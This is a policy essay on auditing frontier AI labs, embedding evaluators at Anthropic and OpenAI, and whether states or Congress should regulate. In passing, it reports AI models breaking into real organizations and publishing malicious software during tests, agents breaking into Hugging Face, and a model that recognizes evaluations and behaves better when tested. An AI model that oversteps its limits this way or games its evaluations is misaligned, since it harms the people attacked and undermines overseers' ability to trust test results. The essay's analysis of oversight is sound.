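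Testing can also cause accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured third-party cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A developer challenging a testing law could argue that the law risks causing such accidents. Auditing documents doesn't carry this risk. A state that wants hands-on tests could require testers to prove first that their systems cannot reach the open internet.

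In the most detailed study, from November 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data for August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The post also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration.

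METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside that study, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Such a finding could matter legally, because if a developer's published framework attaches safeguards to a threshold, California's SB 53 requires the developer to apply them once a model crosses it.

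METR is also losing some of its ability to measure what models can do. It warned in May 2026 that its estimates of the length of task a model can complete become unreliable above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks that hard. Without tasks that a model fails, an auditor cannot tell how far the model's abilities extend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved.

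### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies then interpreted the idea differently.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Earlier that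 week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over publication.

Only METR has this much freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, works in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval before it can publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

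OpenAI's program followed on November 16. It includes Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Apollo will look at whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

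That is much less than employees can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this access with the "employee level" access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

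Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the program as support for a different promise, the White House accord, which is less demanding. No law required either company to keep its September pledge, and the gap between the two voluntary programs is probably the best argument they have produced for a mandate. But both programs go deeper than Illinois's audit in some respects, since the evaluators can study models and training data directly.

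ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The public can't easily check such a figure, but an auditor with access to the company's incident records could.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The Gujarat results make this the best-supported objection to existing audit laws. Legislators know about the problem. According to Keith, Fiefia said at the December panel that Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

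Removing the fee solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money still needs its permission, and the company might not invite a harsh critic back. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. So far METR has fared better than that risk suggests, receiving employee-level access in October after criticizing Anthropic's report in May. But one company's good behavior under heavy public attention is weak evidence of what others would do.

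Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and, at the higher levels, payment by someone other than the company. A state could come closer to the Gujarat system by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund built from fees on every large developer. With eight developers and $1 million audits, the fund would need $8 million a year. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its law, so it has a way to collect the money.

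### Auditing without a settled standard

Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, suggested at the same panel that lawmakers draw on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to give companies an objective way to document compliance. Standards from these bodies would work well for matters like access controls and record-keeping, where other industries have long experience. They would help less in judging how dangerous a model is, because researchers still disagree about how to measure that.

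Assessors can make some well-reasoned judgments without agreed standards. METR did not need an official definition of acceptable risk to object to a weak survey in May. An assessor can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and other experts can check the assessor's reasoning. Disagreements over whether a model has crossed a threshold are harder to resolve. In November, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about whether models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had written. A legislature that attaches penalties to such thresholds should say who settles these disagreements. For a compliance audit, it can also require developers to write thresholds that two competent readers would apply in the same way.

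### Too few auditors

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected to Anthropic's October announcement, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that small will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and that something important will go unread. Checks at different labs also rely on the same few organizations. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and must divide its staff between them.

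A compliance audit needs fewer of these specialists than an adequacy assessment does. An ordinary auditing team can compare access lists, check the dates of tests and find out whether the responsible manager signed off on a release. It can hire a biologist or a machine-learning researcher for the parts it doesn't understand. Brundage and colleagues recommend such subcontracting, together with an accreditation program and a body to audit the auditors. They also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if the industry grows too fast.

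Few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, so a legal requirement would draw people into the work. The first Illinois audits will probably be uneven, because few auditors will have been trained by then. Legislators can reduce this problem by starting with checks that ordinary auditors can do well and adding technical assessments later.

### What a clean report is worth

Even a competent auditor may reassure people too much, partly because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at recognizing tests than earlier models. It commented on being tested, or refused to answer, about 13 percent of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When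 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition, its misbehavior increased in some cases, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier models. A tester who saw only the good behavior would have overestimated the model's safety.

The results of an audit depend heavily on the auditor's skill. If auditors examined 1,000 sets of safeguards, of which 100 were inadequate, and wrongly faulted 5 percent of the 900 sound ones, they would fault 45 sound sets.

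| | Auditor catches 60% of inadequate safeguards | Auditor catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate, but receives a clean report | 40 | 70 |
| Sound, and receives a clean report | 855 | 855 |
| **Chance of inadequacy after a clean report** | **4.5%** | **7.6%** |
| Inadequate, and receives a bad report | 60 | 30 |
| Sound, but receives a bad report | 45 | 45 |
| **Chance of inadequacy after a bad report** | **57%** | **40%** |

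Before any audit, the chance of inadequacy was 10 percent. A clean report from the better auditor cuts that chance by more than half, while one from the weaker auditor cuts it by only about a quarter. The weaker auditor's findings of inadequacy are wrong more often than right, so a regulator that punished developers based on those findings alone would mostly punish developers whose work was adequate.

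The calculation assumes that developers behave the same whether or not anyone audits them. If they relaxed because a clean report was easy to get, and the share of inadequate safeguards rose to 20 percent, safeguards cleared by the weaker auditor would still have about a 16 percent chance of being inadequate. The public would then be worse off than with no audits. If developers reacted as the Gujarat plants did, and the share fell to 5 percent, safeguards cleared by the better auditor would have only about a 2 percent chance of being inadequate.

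Legislators can also make a clean report harder to misread. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level of assurance and the assumptions behind it. They also want it to expire when those assumptions stop holding, for instance because the developer has changed the model or its safeguards. Illinois requires a new audit every year but doesn't make reports expire in this way, so a customer could still rely on a clean report after the developer has replaced every model it covered.

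## Who should decide: the arguments for state and for federal rules

Congress could displace the state frontier laws, and the states could probably defend most of what they have enacted so far. That leaves the policy question of which level of government would regulate frontier AI better.

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) start from a common view in economics that power should go to the most local government that can manage a problem and that bears the full effects of its own choices. By that standard, states are well placed to regulate how a landlord screens tenants with AI. They are less well placed to regulate the training of a model used nationwide, because a few companies with very high fixed costs supply much the same product everywhere.

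### The case for federal rules

Supporters of federal rules argue that both the danger from AI and the cost of regulating it cross state lines. A model trained in Texas could help someone release a virus in Ohio. Texas would gain jobs and tax revenue by requiring few precautions, while the rest of the country shared the danger. And if Illinois required too many, developers and customers in other states would bear most of the cost. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compares such a state to a careless laboratory. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason.

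This is a good argument for a federal rule, but a weaker argument for blocking state laws before a federal rule exists. If Texas does too little, people in Illinois face a danger they had no vote on, and Illinois law may be the only protection they can get. Spillovers can also be beneficial, since anyone in the country will be able to read the audit reports that Illinois makes developers publish.

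Federal agencies also have expertise and secrets that states lack. Thousands of scientists work at the Food and Drug Administration, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear plant. For AI, the closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that it has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. (He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

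He is right about tests for weapons risks, whose results may be classified. But Illinois doesn't ask its own staff to test anything, and most of a compliance audit doesn't require secret information. The federal government also has less expertise than his argument requires. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in 2025 that it was far from matching Britain's AI Security Institute. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC questioned at the December panel whether existing agencies had the expertise to oversee AI.

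The remaining premise is that the burdens of differing state rules outweigh the protection they provide. At the same panel, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He thought small businesses would suffer most, and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. This conflict is real, but it comes from a different area of law. Whether state frontier AI laws conflict in the same way depends on what they require.

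### The case for state rules

The simplest argument for state rules is that Congress has passed none. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, adds that federal politicians who wanted "one rule" had not agreed on what it should be. Until they do, the alternative to state law is whatever developers choose to do.

State laws can also push Congress to act. When many states considered their own rules on nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers began asking for a national law. Carmakers opposed California's emissions limits in the early 1960s, but called for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania considered limits too. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when conflicting laws have started to multiply but are not yet entrenched. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," says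 Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

States also say that they can test different designs and correct their mistakes. Some evidence supports this. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan copied the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Congress can also correct a state. Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a law overriding it.

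But the laboratory analogy has limits. California's and New York's frontier laws are so alike that comparing them will teach very little, and catastrophes are too rare to show which state's rules prevent them. The most useful comparison will be between Illinois and the states without audits. By about 2029, it should show what auditors charge, what they find and whether developers change anything as a result. A federal ban on state audit requirements in 2027 would end that experiment before it produced results.

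The states' third argument is that a weak federal law could freeze protections while the technology changes. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote. He compares permanently dividing power over AI this early to deciding who should regulate electricity five or ten years after its invention. Cities regulated electric power first, then states, and Congress took over interstate wholesale sales only in 1935. Hung (2026) sees the failed ten-year moratorium as part of persistent pressure to centralize power at the expense of states' capacity to regulate. That capacity would be hard to rebuild, since a state barred from regulating for ten years has little reason to keep people who know how to do it.

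A federal agency with broad power to write rules could update them faster than 50 legislatures could. Its rules could also be strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins remind supporters of preemption that critics accuse both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. Preemption that frees a developer from three state disclosure laws might leave it with a single regulator that can delay every model it makes.

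### How much the frontier laws differ

Claims that state AI laws form a patchwork usually rest on counts of bills. In November 2025, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. Nearly nine out of ten had not become law, and many that do pass impose no requirements on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 state AI laws in 2024. Sixteen states had set up bodies to study AI, fifteen had funded research programs, and 22 had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images.

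A better test is to look at what the three frontier AI laws that states have enacted would require of one large developer. The table compares the main duties under each law once all three are fully in force.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Write one document that covers all three |
| Report critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report to all three within 72 hours |
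| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Apply one policy to all staff |
| File company details | No | Yes | Yes | File two similar statements |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes | Hire one auditor a year |

These duties don't conflict. If the developer discovers on Monday morning that someone has stolen a model's weights, it has until Thursday morning to tell New York and Illinois, and it can send California the same report. If life is in imminent danger, it should assume it has 24 hours. The differences mostly mean extra filings, and only the Illinois audit is likely to cost much. A single federal law with an audit requirement, such as the FRONTIER Act, would impose that cost as well.

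Fu and Phillips-Robins reached a similar conclusion in September 2025, when they called the threat of conflicting rules on model development "plausible, but unrealized". Bills in two more states could make such conflicts more likely. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill sets its threshold by how much a developer spends on computing, so it would cover different companies from the three enacted laws. It would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Massachusetts is considering a bill much closer to California's. So far, state bills have become more alike as they moved toward enactment, often under pressure from the industry. That might change after a serious accident, when each state would want to show its own response.

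### The $600 billion estimate

The most widely quoted figure on the cost of state laws comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, is savings on federal contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. A CCIA report found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive on average. Wagener assumes, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would increase AI use among these contractors by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

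The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He adds that gain, which grows to $659 billion in 2035, to the government's baseline forecast and labels the result "GDP With Federal Preemption". Federal taxes take about 17.3 percent of output, and that share of the added output over the forecast period comes to $561 billion.

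But the 1.5 percent is an estimate of AI's whole effect on the economy, not the effect of preempting state laws. The calculation makes sense only if AI would add nothing to economic output as long as states could regulate it. Wagener does not defend that assumption, and it contradicts the other half of his estimate, which assumes that state laws reduce AI use but do not eliminate its benefits. If he had applied the same 20 percent, itself an assumption with no evidence behind it, to the tax calculation, the extra revenue would have been about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion.

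The estimate also leaves out the harms that state laws might prevent, such as fraud, discrimination or a disaster. It covers every state law that singles out AI and doesn't separate out the cost of the frontier laws. If eight large developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit, Illinois's requirement would cost the industry about $80 million over ten years. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $600 billion in federal revenue, but it suggests that audits could account for very little of it.

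Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. His figure for contract savings was higher then, at $65 billion, because he assumed that AI made workers 25 percent more productive. The total more than doubled in the later version because he let the economic gain grow each year instead of holding it at $120 billion. Since the estimate can change that much without any change in state law, it is mainly a forecast about AI.

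There appears to be no independent estimate. Broadband Breakfast notes that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's assumptions, and the other figures in circulation also come from business groups. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law concerned discrimination, and Colorado has since replaced it. The App Association (2025), a trade group for software companies, says compliance makes up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure comes from an EU-funded study, not from research on US state laws.

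Differing state rules probably impose some costs, particularly on companies that sell AI tools for hiring or lending in many states. The visible costs of the frontier laws are small, and nobody has produced a credible estimate of larger hidden ones.

### Who wants what

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect developers from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By July 2026 it was promoting what Lehane called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts them nationally. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to add rules to SB 53.

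The following month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and said OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress passed them. He endorsed California's two bills on auditors and supported audits in Massachusetts. He also acknowledged that the company had reconsidered some bills it had not endorsed before. But OpenAI still supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place.

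Anthropic has been more consistent. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company preferred a uniform federal approach but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic would accept preemption in exchange for serious federal rules, and supported state laws in the meantime.

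Google and Meta have argued less visibly. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, lists both among the companies CCIA lobbies for, though a trade group's members may not all share its position. Investors have opposed state rules more openly. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, argues that state rules burden start-ups. Butler wrote in December 2025 that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that year.

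The White House's position has changed little. Its March 2026 framework would let states apply general laws on fraud and child protection to AI developers, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A month earlier, the White House had told Utah's Senate leader that Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, but Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reports.

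Other Republicans disagree with the President. In late 2025, Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed putting preemption in the defense bill because they thought it violated federalism, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*. But Senator Ted Cruz has led the effort for a moratorium.

Governors have shown their positions mainly by signing or vetoing bills, and their decisions do not split neatly by party. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's law on discrimination. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed that law with reservations and later called a special session to reconsider it. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

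State attorneys general have been more united. Colorado's Phil Weiser threatened to sue over the President's executive order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to the administration's plans, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Civil-society groups mostly oppose a federal ceiling, but some would accept strong enough federal rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the later FRONTIER Act was better but objected that it preempts state law and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Butler told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

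Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold that view could reasonably want either a federal law or a state one.

Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the side they take. A company that sells nationwide saves money under a single rule, even a poor one. State attorneys general would lose enforcement power if federal rules replaced state laws, and state legislators would lose influence over a major industry. Audit firms gain clients under either system. A large developer may also favor rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Reason raises this suspicion about Anthropic, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned OpenAI's motives for asking California to add rules. The suspicion is weaker for the frontier laws, because their heavier duties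 start at $500 million in annual revenue and few start-ups earn that much.

None of this makes the arguments wrong, but people are more convincing when their position has a downside for them. OpenAI will have to pay for the Illinois audits it supports, and Fiefia promoted his bill even though a President from his own party opposed it.

### Designs between the two

Legislators could leave the rules to the 50 states, pass one federal law that displaces state rules, or divide the work between the states and the federal government. There are several ways to divide it, and legislators could combine them.

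| Design | Does it need Congress? | Can states demand more? | Duplicate work for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Yes | Yes | Some |
| States recognize each other's audits | No | Yes, on matters the shared audit does not cover | Little |
| States accept a federal audit | No, but a suitable federal audit must exist | Yes | Little |
| Identical state laws | No | Only by departing from the shared text | Repeated filings |
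| States enforce federal rules | Yes | Not unless federal law also allows it | Little |
| Preemption waits for federal duties | Yes | Only until those duties begin | Some, for a limited time |

A federal floor would address states' fear of a weak federal law, since any state could add to it, but it wouldn't give developers one national rule. Butler thinks a strong enough federal law would become the common standard in practice, because states would have little reason to add to it, and courts could resolve direct conflicts. That is plausible, but developers would have to trust states not to add their own requirements.

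Congress could compromise, as it did on car emissions. It let California apply to set standards stricter than the federal ones and let other states adopt California's, so carmakers faced at most two sets of rules. Congress could similarly let states choose between the federal audit and one stricter version.

Mutual recognition of audits would reduce duplication. If five states each required a $1 million annual audit, a developer might pay $5 million a year for five reviews of the same records. If the states recognized each other's audits, it would pay for one, plus perhaps a short supplement on any duty unique to one state. But the developer could choose the state with the easiest rules, and that state's lenient audit would then count everywhere. To prevent this, the states would have to agree on minimum standards for auditors' independence and access, and on who receives the full report.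 Recognition would have no effect until a second state requires audits, but states could write the standards now. California's new independence rules for auditors would be a good starting point.

Illinois can already accept a federal audit, and it keeps the power to penalize a developer that breaks the federal standard even if federal officials don't act. But each state decides for itself whether the federal audit is good enough. If Illinois accepted it and Michigan didn't, the developer would need a second audit. States could reduce that risk by adopting the same test for equivalence and by reviewing their approval whenever the federal rules change.

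OpenAI uses "reverse federalism" to mean that states pass identical laws. Its list of essential elements includes independent audits, so California and New York would have to add them before their laws matched Illinois's. The approach needs no help from Congress, but it slows improvement, because a state that discovers a flaw must either persuade the others to fix it too or break the uniformity. Lehane says that harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place, but he also warns states against "policy creep", and a legislature that wanted a stronger audit might take that as a request to stop.

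**State enforcement of federal rules** has worked as a compromise before. The administration of George H. W. Bush was at first skeptical of preempting state nutrition labels, and state leaders worried that distant federal officials would not protect consumers. Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration then supported the bill. The FRONTIER Act borrows this approach and lets attorneys general who opt in enforce its duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This protects people if a federal agency neglects its job, but not if the federal rule is too weak, because states can enforce only what Congress wrote.

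Delaying preemption until federal duties are in place is the least demanding change and faces few strong objections. Bullock argues that Congress should displace state laws only after deciding how it wants to regulate, and only on the subjects its own rules cover. If Congress blocks the states first, it will have much less reason to pass its own rules, because the companies that wanted preemption will already have it. Keeping state duties in force for another year would add little to developers' burden, since they already publish frameworks for California.

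If Congress passed the July FRONTIER Act in March 2027 with this change, a developer might have to hire an auditor for Illinois in January 2028 and another for the federal government that March. Congress could avoid this duplication by letting one audit satisfy both laws in the first year.

Bullock also wants preemption to expire. He thinks even three years may be too long for AI and suggests that two might be short enough. But if the two years began with the first federal audits, they would cover only about two rounds, which is not much evidence of whether the system works. Three years from that point would give Congress more evidence, provided that states could still add protections in the meantime.

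A combination of federal and state rules could meet most of the serious arguments on both sides. Federal experts would test models for weapons risks, one audit would satisfy both federal and state law, attorneys general could enforce it, and states could still require more. Developers would have no guarantee that the rules would stay the same in every state. But Schruers told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". A shared audit would provide much of the consistency he wants, and the industry's response to such an offer would show how much it cares about the remaining differences.
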